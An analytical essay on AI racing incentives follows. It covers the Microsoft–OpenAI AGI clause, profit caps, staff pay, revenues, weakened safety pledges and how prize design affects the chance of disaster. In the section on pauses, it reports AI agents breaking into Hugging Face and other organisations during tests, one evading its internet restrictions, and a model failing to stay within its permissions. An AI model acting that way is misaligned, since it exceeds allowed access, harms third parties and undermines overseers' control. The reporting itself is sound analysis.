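*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause to July 2019, when Microsoft made its first investment of $1 billion and OpenAI planned to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to it. OpenAI would keep whatever it built after reaching AGI. A lot of money therefore depended on when OpenAI reached AGI, and until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when that was. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early, based on one impressive model.

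OpenAI's public definition of AGI was vague, but Willison quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a more precise one in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion in total. Because this definition was based on earning power rather than intelligence, a moderately capable system with a billion paying customers might have qualified, and a far more intelligent one might not have if it was too dangerous to sell.

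The two companies rewrote the terms twice, first in October 2025 and then in April 2026:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who confirms AGI | An expert panel, after OpenAI declares it | Nobody needs to |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, including models built after AGI | Until 2032, but not exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel confirms AGI, or 2030 if sooner | OpenAI is winding it down, except where Microsoft needs it to sell products |
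| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel confirms AGI | Until 2030, up to a cap |

Under the October terms, OpenAI would have saved money by reaching AGI sooner. The Irish Times puts the revenue share at 20%. OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a year's payments at that rate would total about $8 billion. If the terms had lasted, a panel decision one year earlier would have saved OpenAI roughly that much.

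This rewarded OpenAI for reaching AGI sooner but gave it no reason to race rivals, because Anthropic couldn't have taken the $8 billion by reaching AGI first. Microsoft's interests were mixed, since AGI would have ended its revenue share but presumably raised the value of its stake in OpenAI, which OpenAI put at about 27% in October 2025.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service prompted the negotiations in which the companies dropped the clause. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights in exchange for certainty. Reducing the pressure on OpenAI doesn't seem to have been the reason for the change. Microsoft (2026) now describes the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

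### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon's investment in OpenAI looked for a while like another payment for AGI. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion immediately and another $35 billion later. GeekWire examined the filings and found two events that would oblige Amazon to pay the second sum: a stock market listing by OpenAI, and a milestone that the companies had blacked out.

Several journalists guessed that the milestone was AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a reason to doubt this when he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." But he was talking about deals that end when AGI is reached, so his remark doesn't quite rule out a payment triggered by reaching it.

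Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by the end of July, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI hadn't gone public, and Amazon didn't explain the payment. LiFO's *Amazon*, a Greek summary of a Financial Times report, says OpenAI hadn't met either condition. Amazon was free to buy the remaining shares at any time, so the payment isn't evidence that OpenAI had reached any milestone, let alone AGI.

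Amazon has also committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic and had paid $18 billion of it by July. An investor with large stakes in two competitors gains less when one takes customers from the other, and loses both investments if a catastrophe destroys both companies. In Gan's terms, such an investor should care less about which company wins and more about the risk of catastrophe. But Amazon doesn't decide when either company trains or releases a model, and the people who do have most of their shares in one company.

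### OpenAI's limit on profits

OpenAI once tried to limit the reward for success. It began as a non-profit, but by 2019 it had concluded that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power. It expected to need billions of dollars, which a non-profit would struggle to raise. It therefore announced a "capped-profit" company, which could offer shares to investors and staff but would pay them only up to an agreed limit (OpenAI, 2019).

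The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that went to the non-profit. For example, someone who invested $10 million would keep up to $1 billion of their share of the profits, and the non-profit would get the rest.

The cap therefore did nothing to discourage rushing towards an ordinary commercial success. It would have weakened the financial motive only for an enormous success, but that is what investors in AGI hope for. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a competitive race that would make it hard to prioritise safety. No such merger has taken place.

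Later investors negotiated their own profit caps. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, says that Altman described the cap in 2021 as "single digits now". A cap that low could start to limit returns quite soon. If OpenAI issued no more shares, an investor who bought in at a valuation of $100 billion with a cap of five times their investment would gain nothing more once OpenAI was worth $500 billion.

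In May 2025 Altman wrote to OpenAI's staff that the cap on investors' returns had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many such companies. This is reasonable for a company, because investors who dislike a cap can go elsewhere. In the racing models, however, a cap is more useful when there are several competitors, because a large reward does the most harm when several developers are close enough to win it.

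Investors also had some leverage. In 2025, SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, part of it from partners, and disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. Keeping the cap would have been very expensive, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI removed it for money alone.

OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders. Investors and staff now hold ordinary shares with no limit on their value. The foundation received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the price rises steeply. If OpenAI's value increases by $100 billion, the foundation gains about $26 billion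 and the other shareholders gain about $74 billion. The non-profit would have received all of any gain above the old cap.

Anthropic has a weaker version of the same idea. It has set aside just under 5% of its shares for a subsidiary devoted to public benefit, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Each time the share price rises by 50%, the board may add up to another 2%.

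### Pay

Researchers' pay rose sharply in 2025, when Meta recruited for a new superintelligence laboratory. In June, Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few senior people had received such offers, and that the money wasn't simply a signing bonus. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted about $250 million over four years after turning down half as much.

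Nobody has reported that these offers depended on building a particular system. Meta was paying to hire people, most of whom already worked on AI. Such offers may move a capability from one company to another without making it arrive sooner, as happens when an industry bids for a fixed number of specialists. They could still encourage racing, because a company that falls behind may lose its best researchers as well as its customers.

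Most of the financial reward comes as shares. OpenAI's staff received $2.6 billion in shares in the third quarter of 2026, about 25% of the company's revenue, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which cites CNBC. In October 2025 employees sold shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. By November 2026 investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion, so shares worth $1 million at the earlier price would have risen to as much as $2.5 million. Shares can therefore reward staff for reaching AGI without a separate bonus.

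Each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell 3,378,378 shares, worth $280 million at the final price of $83, when the company went public in November 2026. They have made non-binding pledges to eventually give away 80% of their shares.

Tesla has gone furthest in linking an executive's pay to AI products. In November 2025 its shareholders approved an award for Elon Musk that could be worth about $1 trillion over ten years. He gets each of its 12 parts only if Tesla reaches both a stock market value and an operating target. The operating targets include a million robotaxis in service, a million robots delivered and ten million active subscriptions to its driving software. Musk could collect even if Waymo reached a million robotaxis first, but the ten-year limit still gives him a reason to hurry. He also has some reason to make the products safe, because the award depends on sales and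 on permission to operate.

### What customers and investors pay

Market rewards are larger than any of these. The figures below are best treated as unaudited, because Anthropic's cover only part of a year, for which companies normally publish unaudited accounts, and OpenAI's come from reporters' unnamed sources.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | About $17 billion |
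| Growth since the previous quarter | Nearly 50% | About 47% |
| Valuation, November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $1.5 trillion at the offer price |

The revenue figures are from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, which warns that the two companies have counted revenue differently. *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) gives OpenAI's annual revenue as close to $70 billion, but $10 billion in a quarter implies only $40 billion a year. Either revenue jumped at the very end of the quarter or the larger figure includes something else, such as contracts that customers haven't paid for yet.

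Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. Its shares closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. OpenAI had hoped to raise up to $30 billion that month at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but raised $15 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*.

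Some of this money depends on capability. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's recovery in the third quarter partly to competitive new models, though also to steep price cuts. But the market isn't winner-take-all, at least for now. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue grew by about $5 billion and OpenAI's by about $3 billion. If both companies can grow that fast at once, much of what each has at stake, the part Gan calls enterprise value, doesn't depend on beating the other.

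Delaying a model is still expensive. Goel's *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month. If holding back a model delayed all of that growth by one month, the company would earn about $10 billion less over the following year. The actual cost would probably be lower, because sales of existing models would continue to grow.

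Debts and contracts add to the pressure. Anthropic has promised to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, more than its present revenue, and it must pay much of this even if demand is lower than expected. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion from its operations in the third quarter, before counting the shares it gave to staff. Neither company can go long without new money, and investors are more likely to provide it to a company with a strong new model.

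### Signs that money weakened safety commitments

The most quoted example is from 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a pledge it had held since 2023 to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place for a more dangerous model. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic has replaced its pledge to pause with regular risk reports, outside review in certain cases, and a list of safety goals that it calls non-binding. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on Substack, points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in the same month as this change. It describes the change as the latest of several, each made at a higher valuation than the last. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with vaguer ones, and SaferAI, an organisation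 that grades how AI companies manage risk, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

The timing is weak evidence that money influenced the decision, because Anthropic's valuation was rising so fast that almost any decision, including one to be more careful, would have coincided with a higher valuation. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, gave TIME a different explanation, saying it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". His explanation describes a race, but he could have worried about competitors getting ahead for reasons other than money.

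Employees have complained about pressure too. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned two weeks before the policy changed. He wrote that the organisation constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most, but he didn't say whether the pressure was financial. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, wrote when he left in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

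Employees who resign in protest have seen more than outsiders can, but they are unlikely to be typical. Their departures may also affect the company. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, before his shares vested, and warned that AI could kill all humans. If the most worried employees give up their shares and leave, the remaining staff will be less worried on average, even if money hasn't changed anyone's mind.

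Shares also gave OpenAI a way to discourage criticism. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI then said it had never cancelled anyone's shares and wouldn't do so. This is the best evidence here that money could hide a safety problem, because employees who wanted to remain free to criticize the company risked losing a measurable amount of money.

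The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 is harder to interpret. After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Employees therefore had a financial reason to want Altman back, but many may simply have trusted him more than the board. The board also hadn't cited a particular safety decision as its reason for dismissing him.

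### Signs that it didn't

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. For the next two weeks, OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic had found that its own models had breached three organisations during tests, and it paused some riskier training for several weeks.

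OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. The company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests.

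These decisions were costly. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a quarter and was about to ask investors for up to $30 billion, so it had a strong financial incentive to release a new flagship model in October. A company that cared only about its next funding round might have released a restricted version and hoped nothing went wrong.

But caution can also be profitable, so a chief executive who thought only about profit might also have paused in September. A model that breaks into other companies' computers would frighten business customers and invite lawsuits. The US Senate and the Federal Trade Commission were already investigating. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers for allegedly building models they knew could cause catastrophic harm.

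The first pause also did little to delay OpenAI's products. The company began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on its largest training run.

### Why the evidence doesn't isolate money

Money could be a motive for either decision, but so could other concerns. A company may drop a pledge to pause because it wants revenue, fears that a less careful competitor will build AGI first, has come to believe that its models are safer than it had thought, or wants to look realistic to customers and governments. A company may pause because it has decided that its models are more dangerous than it had thought, or because it wants to protect its reputation or income.

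The motives also strengthen one another. Companies fear a competitor more if it can use its profits to buy more computing power. People who hold valuable shares may find it easier to believe that the next model is safe, without deciding to put money first.

Amodei's public statements have the same problem. In September he urged the industry to slow down, and said that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The appeal may be sincere, and it went against Anthropic's interest in fast growth, but a company near the front would also benefit from a slowdown that kept every company in its current position. On the day of the listing he promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary over safety and "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders control 50.1%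 of the votes on most matters, so they have the power to keep that promise even if other shareholders object, but their own shares still give them a financial reason to break it.

Better evidence would come from cases where only the financial incentives differ, such as similar decisions by people with and without valuable shares. Hill and Stein had a comparison close to this in protein research, because the consortia's scientists had less to gain from publishing first. No frontier laboratory offers an equally good comparison. Anthropic's listing changed its finances on a known date, but its models, its competitors and the law are changing at the same time.

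A costly delay would also be more convincing if the company made it before any public accident and while its competitors continued. OpenAI came fairly close when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It did so because of an internal test rather than because the model had harmed anyone, and no law required it to. But this followed a summer of break-ins by OpenAI's own agents, and two investigations were under way, so we can't tell whether it would have shelved the model otherwise.

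## Is a small prize too small to matter?

A $1 million prize is tiny compared with the rewards AI companies already compete for. OpenAI took in that much about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A frontier laboratory is unlikely to skip a safety test or move a launch date to win the prize, and most prize rules would require it to publish its code to collect the money. The laboratories would also race without the prize, because customers, investors and other sponsors would keep paying them even if one cautious sponsor did not.

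People have made this objection about larger sums. In December 2024 the trading firm XTX Markets and Renaissance Philanthropy, which advises donors, announced $9.2 million in grants for AI tools for mathematics. Under *Announcement AI for Math Fund* on LessWrong, a site where people debate AI risk, one commenter disliked the fund but wasn't "sure it matters at all", and thought it might at most slightly speed up something Google DeepMind would finish anyway. DeepMind announced a system of gold-medal standard the following July, without XTX's prize money.

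### What $1 million does in the model

For a rough check, we can use the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which *s* = *μ*/(*en*) and *e* is the share of the value of winning that a team loses if a safe rival wins instead. With five teams and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is 1 − 1/(5*e*).

This example is made up and doesn't come from the paper. Suppose winning is worth $1 trillion to each team and losing to a safe rival is worth $500 billion. Then *e* is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 60%. A $1 million prize raises *e* to 0.5000005 and increases the chance of disaster by about 0.00004 percentage points.

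Now suppose winning is worth only $1 million and losing is worth $500,000. The same prize doubles the value of winning to $2 million, so a losing team gets three-quarters less than the winner. That raises *e* to 0.75 and the chance of disaster to about 73%.

Both results assume that the sponsor pays only if the winner avoids a disaster. If it pays as soon as someone wins, the formula becomes *s* = (*μ*/*n* − *P*)/*e*, where *P* is the prize as a fraction of the value of winning. The value of *s* can't fall below zero.

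| Value of winning | Chance of disaster if the sponsor pays only for a safe success | Chance of disaster if it pays at once |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 73% | 100% |
| $10 million | 63% | 80% |
| $100 million | 60.4% | 62% |
| $1 billion | 60.04% | 60.2% |
| $1 trillion | 60.00004% | 60.0002% |

In every row, losing is worth half as much as winning, and the chance without a prize is 60%. If the richest teams already considered a rival's success nearly as bad as a disaster (*e* = 0.9), the effect of a prize paid only for safe success would be about 16 times smaller still. This supports the view that a prize adds little to an already fierce race.

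Small teams respond most to small prizes, but they are the least able to cause a catastrophe. In the first row, "disaster" might mean only that a puzzle-solving program doesn't work. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney expects cash to motivate independent, academic and non-profit researchers more than it motivates staff at frontier companies, and suggests limiting some safety prizes to researchers outside those companies. A capability prize would probably appeal to much the same people.

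A prize's small size is reassuring only if dangerous work is expensive. A small team can now start from a powerful free model that another company paid to train, as Tufa Labs did in the ARC Prize. In some fields, such as finding flaws in software, a few people could do serious harm with a model like that. If AI agents take over much of the research, it will also be harder to judge what a team can build from its size.

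A small team can also supply an idea that a large laboratory then uses. The model doesn't include this, because in it only the winning team can cause a disaster. If a contest requires winners to publish, a harmless program could contain a method that becomes dangerous with a thousand times the computing power.

### If one funder holds back

One funder can't end the race, because other money will remain, but its own prize may still have an effect. The prize would make no difference only if somebody else would offer much the same prize, or if the entrants would do the same work without one.

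If the ARC Prize had not been offered, it seems unlikely that another sponsor would have offered an identical one. Knoop told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that he had spent a year asking people he knew about the benchmark, and that very few had heard of it. Few sponsors can have been waiting to put $1 million behind it. By contrast, XTX had already launched a $10 million prize in AI for mathematics and several laboratories were working on the same problems, so a smaller sponsor that stayed out would have changed less.

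At least one large funder considered whether its own grants could do harm by speeding up AI. In November 2023, Ajeya Cotra's team at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy invited proposals for measuring what language models can do. She wrote in *My team at Open Philanthropy just launched two requests for proposals* that she thought speeding up AI was harmful, other things being equal, but expected the benefits of better measurement to outweigh that harm. She asked 47 fairly senior people who worked full-time on reducing extreme risks from AI whether the grants would do more good than harm. Thirty replied, and 25 were positive.

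Cotra was worried about the "unilateralist's curse", in which several people can each act alone, so the most optimistic can go ahead even if most of the others think it is a mistake. Suppose ten funders consider a harmful prize, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one pays for it is 65%. If one of them decides never to fund such prizes, the chance falls only to 61%. If all ten agree to act only when a majority approves, it falls below 0.1%.

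So a funder that consults others, and gets them to do the same, can achieve far more than one that quietly abstains. But real funders read the same arguments and often make the same mistakes, so a majority vote protects against error less than it does in this example. Cotra's survey has that weakness too, because the people she asked worked in one field and some may have relied on Open Philanthropy's grants. In addition, 17 of them didn't answer.

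### Attention and status

A prize may attract far more attention than the money alone would. ARC Prize offers entrants "public recognition" as well as money, and a researcher can still list a win on job applications years later.

Chollet told Patel that so few people knew his benchmark, ARC, before 2024 because researchers gather around tests that are already partly solvable. One group makes a breakthrough, others try to beat it, and the test becomes famous. ARC was too hard for that to happen, so a prize may have drawn the attention that an early breakthrough brings to other benchmarks.

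The prize money wasn't the only source of publicity, though. Kamradt recalls in *How the cofounder of Zapier recruited me to run a $1M AI competition* that Chollet and Knoop appeared on Patel's podcast on launch day. The podcast might have made the benchmark famous even without the prize, or Patel might not have covered the benchmark without it. Only a comparison of equally publicised benchmarks with and without prizes could separate the effect of the money from the effect of the publicity.

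The attention a prize attracts could also do harm, regardless of the amount offered. EA Forum's *AI race*, a reference page on a site about how to do the most good, warns that public leaders may make cooperation harder when they describe AI as a winner-take-all contest. A widely reported prize for whoever reaches AGI first could spread the same idea, even if no laboratory wanted the money. This is a guess until someone shows that such announcements change what companies or governments do.

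### A target that laboratories adopt

The leading laboratories published ARC scores without competing for the prize, so a sponsor might influence them just by making a test famous. Most of the public debate about this influence has been about all benchmarks, not only those with prizes.

Charlie Steiner pointed out in the LessWrong post *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?* that a company building an AI to do machine-learning research would find it useful to know where its system was weak. One reply said that developers don't lack benchmarks, so another was "extremely unlikely" to make much difference to progress. Another reply argued that laboratories already have their own private tests, and that public ones mainly help everyone else follow what is happening.

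Guthmann (2026), in *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, asked whether benchmarks do more good than harm on average ("EV" means expected value). He listed better forecasting among their benefits and faster development among their costs. According to a reply in that discussion, which credits the general point to Michael Dickens, benchmarks could speed up AI because companies may compete for the top score, use the tests to measure their own progress, and attract investors with the results. A company could gain far more from those investors than from the prize.

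Chollet's account suggests that the ARC Prize changed what laboratories published more than what they tried. He told Patel that the big laboratories had attempted ARC before the prize and kept quiet because they did badly. Companies had also raised their scores on MMLU and MATH, two tests that Patel notes were created by students and that became well known without a large prize.

Published scores can't settle the question. Better evidence would be a laboratory's internal record of how many people and how much computing power it assigned to ARC-like tasks before and after June 2024. Researchers would still need to compare any increase with the laboratory's work on similar tests that had no prize.

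### New people

Kamradt, who helps run the contest, believes that prize money attracts people who otherwise wouldn't take part. He says the organisers modelled it on a prize for reading ancient scrolls buried by a volcano. Patel told Chollet that the winner of that prize, Luke Farritor, was a 22-year-old who had been listening to Patel's podcast. Farritor is a good example of a prize attracting someone a grant-maker might have overlooked, but entrants who would have done the same work without a prize don't get that kind of press coverage.

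The commenter who doubted that the AI for Math Fund mattered still worried that it might draw mathematically minded people into work on AI capabilities, and that it would mostly appeal to those who favoured going "full-steam-ahead". Another commenter defended the fund because some approaches to safety need AI that can prove mathematically that a system will behave as intended. On that view, the people the fund attracts could be working on what safety research needs.

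A small prize could matter if it draws new people into the field and they stay. If a $1 million contest led ten people to spend ten years on capability research that they wouldn't otherwise have done, the sponsor would have paid $10,000 for each year of work, far less than a salary. No one knows whether any contest has had this effect. To find out, researchers would have to follow entrants' careers for years and compare them with the careers of similar people who didn't enter.

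A grant-maker can at least ask in advance whether a project would happen without the money. The AI for Math Fund, for example, invited projects that were "unlikely to occur under business-as-usual conditions". The sponsor of an open prize, by contrast, has to pay whoever meets the target, including someone who had nearly finished before the prize was announced.

### Chollet's case for neglected ideas

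A prize may have more effect than its size relative to the AI industry suggests if the industry is ignoring a crucial idea. Chollet told Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He said the company had led other laboratories to stop publishing, and had set off so much excitement about language models that little else got money or attention. He also said progress was faster in 2015 and 2016, when about a thousandth as many people worked on AI, because they tried more directions.

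ARC Prize estimated that more than $20 billion went to companies working on non-general AI in 2023. A $1 million prize is less than one twenty-thousandth of that. But if researchers were spending only $5 million a year on a neglected alternative, the same prize could increase its funding by a fifth. According to Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet* (2024), the organisers wanted to redirect research towards designs that might lead to AGI, and to keep breakthroughs from remaining trade secrets.

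People who fear AGI could accept all of this and reach the opposite conclusion about the prize. If Chollet was right, closed laboratories had accidentally delayed AGI by five to ten years, giving the world more time to prepare. A contest that undid 1% of that delay would bring AGI forward by between 18 and 37 days. Anyone who expects the prize to speed up AGI can't also dismiss its risks by saying that a million dollars is too little to matter.

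Later results weakened the claim that language models were a detour. Chollet doubted in June that one would score 80% on ARC within a year, but OpenAI's o3 passed that mark in December, using a setting that took 172 times as much computing power as its lower one. Willison quotes Chollet calling this a "surprising and important" advance, with an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models had never shown. Chollet could fairly reply that progress had needed more than larger models, as he had said, but a closed company had still made that progress.

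ARC Prize (2025) claims that its benchmark "catalyzed" several open methods that improve an answer in repeated steps. This claim needs independent evidence, because the organisers have to show sponsors that the contest works. Useful evidence would include when the methods' inventors started work, what they would otherwise have worked on, and whether larger laboratories later used the results.

### Many small prizes

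Prizes that are negligible individually might matter together. The first progress prize from the AI Mathematical Olympiad's $10 million fund was $1.048 million, according to the AIMO Prize's *Updates* page. Renshaw (2023), in *AI Math Olympiad Prize*, welcomed the fund's size and the requirement to share models publicly.

That fund, the 2026 ARC Prize, the K Prize and DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge total about $43 million, which OpenAI earned in less than ten hours. In the trillion-dollar example, prizes would have to total about $26 billion to raise the chance of disaster by one percentage point, or $5 billion if sponsors paid at once. This calculation overstates the danger because it counts prizes for mathematics, puzzles and software repair as one reward for winning the same race.

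A series of modest prizes could achieve more than one large prize that nobody wins, if entrants can build on earlier results. Knoop planned to stop each year's ARC contest in November and spend the winter spreading the best methods, so that everyone could start the next round from there. But each new contest also has to attract entrants, and the fiftieth prize for an AI benchmark will probably get less attention than the first. To see how much later entries depend on earlier ones, testers could remove the parts of the published code that came from earlier winners and measure how far the score falls.

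### A tiny chance of a vast harm

Even a very small rise in risk matters if the harm is large enough. If the disaster killed all 8 billion people alive, a rise of 0.00004 percentage points would amount to 3,200 deaths on average, or 16,000 if the sponsor paid at once. Few philanthropists would knowingly spend $1 million on a prize that did that much expected harm.

A laboratory can't shorten a safety test by a millionth, so almost every prize of this size would leave its decisions unchanged. But the average harm could still be as large as the formula suggests if one such prize in a million tipped a close decision the wrong way and that decision mattered enough.

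The estimate is weak because it comes from a model with invented stakes, and no experiment could detect an effect of that size. An effect so small could just as easily be in the opposite direction. If a prize led laboratories to share methods openly, they might have less to gain from racing, as Gan found when he assumed full and immediate publication. If a public test gave governments slightly earlier warning of a dangerous capability, that benefit could also outweigh the harm.

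The same multiplication works for benefits. About 170,000 people die each day. If a safe AGI prevented 1% of those deaths, bringing it forward by two days would save about 3,400 people, slightly more than the 3,200 expected deaths in the example. A sponsor therefore can't use the calculation to decide whether to offer the prize without already knowing whether the prize does more to reduce the danger or to increase it. Records of how entrants and laboratories changed their work after a prize would help answer that question, even if nobody could ever measure the effect on the chance of catastrophe.

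## Can a capability be rewarded without feeding a race?

Sponsors can choose what a prize pays for, when the contest ends and what winners must do to collect the money, though they can't control how people respond. Governments and companies can go further and reduce what the winner of the commercial race keeps.

### Paying for defence

A sponsor worried about racing could pay for abilities that mainly protect people, such as repairing software or detecting when an AI agent exceeds its permissions. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, for example, gave more points for repairing a flaw than for finding one.

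Many protective abilities also have harmful uses. A system has to find a software flaw before it can repair it, and an attacker only needs to find it. A sponsor could reduce this risk by telling entrants where each flaw is and paying only for the repair. But a program that is good at rewriting complicated code may also be good at the programming needed for AI research. A prize for AI that does safety research has the same problem, because both safety and capability researchers train models, run experiments and interpret the results. Narrow targets are less risky. A tool that checks an agent's activity logs for stolen passwords has few other uses, though it also protects against less.

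Better safety research might encourage developers to speed up. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the laboratories did not speed up. But they raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Speeding up cancels about a quarter of the benefit here, and at most about a third in the other cases he reports. A prize that led to new safety research would therefore still be worthwhile in his model.

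### Deadlines

A prize for the best entry at a deadline removes the reward for finishing early. But if the judges rank entries by capability, speed still helps a team win, because a team that works faster will have a better entry by the closing date. Speed stops mattering only if the score has a ceiling that several teams can reach in time, and then the sponsor needs a way to break ties. Netflix broke a tie for its $1 million prize by time of submission, and the winning team had submitted 20 minutes earlier.

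Gan's model includes a prize that gives no advantage to speed, but it is a lottery. Few sponsors would want a lottery, because it wouldn't reward good work either.

A deadline can also cause haste, as it did in the Dole Air Race. If the contest were held regularly, a team would lose less by missing a deadline. Suppose a team has a 40% chance of winning with an entry it hasn't finished checking. If the contest happens only once, the team loses that whole chance by missing the deadline to finish its checks. If it can enter next year with a 30% chance, waiting lowers its chance of winning by only 10 percentage points. This won't help a team that runs out of money before the next contest.

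### One prize or several

Benny Moldovanu and Aner Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, asked how a sponsor should divide a fixed sum to get the most total effort from entrants who know only their own ability. If each extra unit of effort is no harder than the last, a single prize is best. A second prize encourages entrants of middling ability, but it gives the most able less reason to compete for first place, and their effort falls by more than the others' rises. If each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, several prizes can work better.

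A sponsor who fears a race may want the leaders to ease off. In the simple theory that Bull and colleagues tested, effort depends on the difference between the prizes. Replacing a single $1 million prize for two contestants with prizes of $700,000 and $300,000 cuts that difference from $1 million to $400,000. If the cost of effort rises with the square of effort, effort falls by 60%.

The sponsor may get less original work as a result. Joshua Graff Zivin and Elizabeth Lyons ran an innovation contest with a large life-sciences company for their paper *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (2021). Some entrants competed for a single prize and others for the same total divided among the ten best entries. The single prize produced more novel work, especially from teams. That difference matters to a sponsor like the ARC Prize, which wants new ideas. The experiment didn't test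 whether the single prize also made people less careful.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a sponsor can make disaster less likely by sharing the prize money among all the teams. In the earlier example with five teams (*e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 1), a prize that doubles the value of a safe success raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 73%. If the sponsor instead divides the same sum equally among all five teams whenever the winner avoids disaster, the chance falls to 52%, because every team has more to lose from a disaster and no more to gain from winning. However, a team could then collect its share without doing any useful work. The model doesn't account for this because it takes each team's capability as given.

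### Paying only for safe entries

A sponsor could instead refuse to pay for any system that fails a safety test. Suppose a sponsor pays the same five teams as soon as one wins, but only if the winner's safety level is at least 0.8. Without the prize, the teams would choose a level of 0.4.

If the other four teams meet the standard, a team that cuts corners does best by dropping to about 0.7. This raises its chance of winning from 20% to 30% but gives up any chance of the prize. A prize worth 5% of the value of success is enough to prevent this, and the chance of disaster is then 20% instead of 60%.

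But if the other four stay at 0.4, a team that meets the standard alone has less than a 2% chance of winning, and persuading it to do so would take a prize worth about twice the value of success. The small prize therefore works only if each team expects the others to comply, so the sponsor might need commitments from all of them before the contest starts.

"Small" here also means small relative to what the teams already stand to gain. A prize worth 5% of that gain would be $50,000 for a team that values success at $1 million, but $50 billion for a company that values it at $1 trillion, which is far more than any prize sponsor could offer.

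The example assumes that the sponsor can measure safety exactly. A real test covers only some dangers, and entrants will prepare for it. The test also applies only to the system they submit, so a winner could later remove the system's safeguards or connect it to tools that the judges never saw. Holding back half the money for a year would help with faults that appear soon after release, but not with those that take longer.

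### Rewarding careful developers

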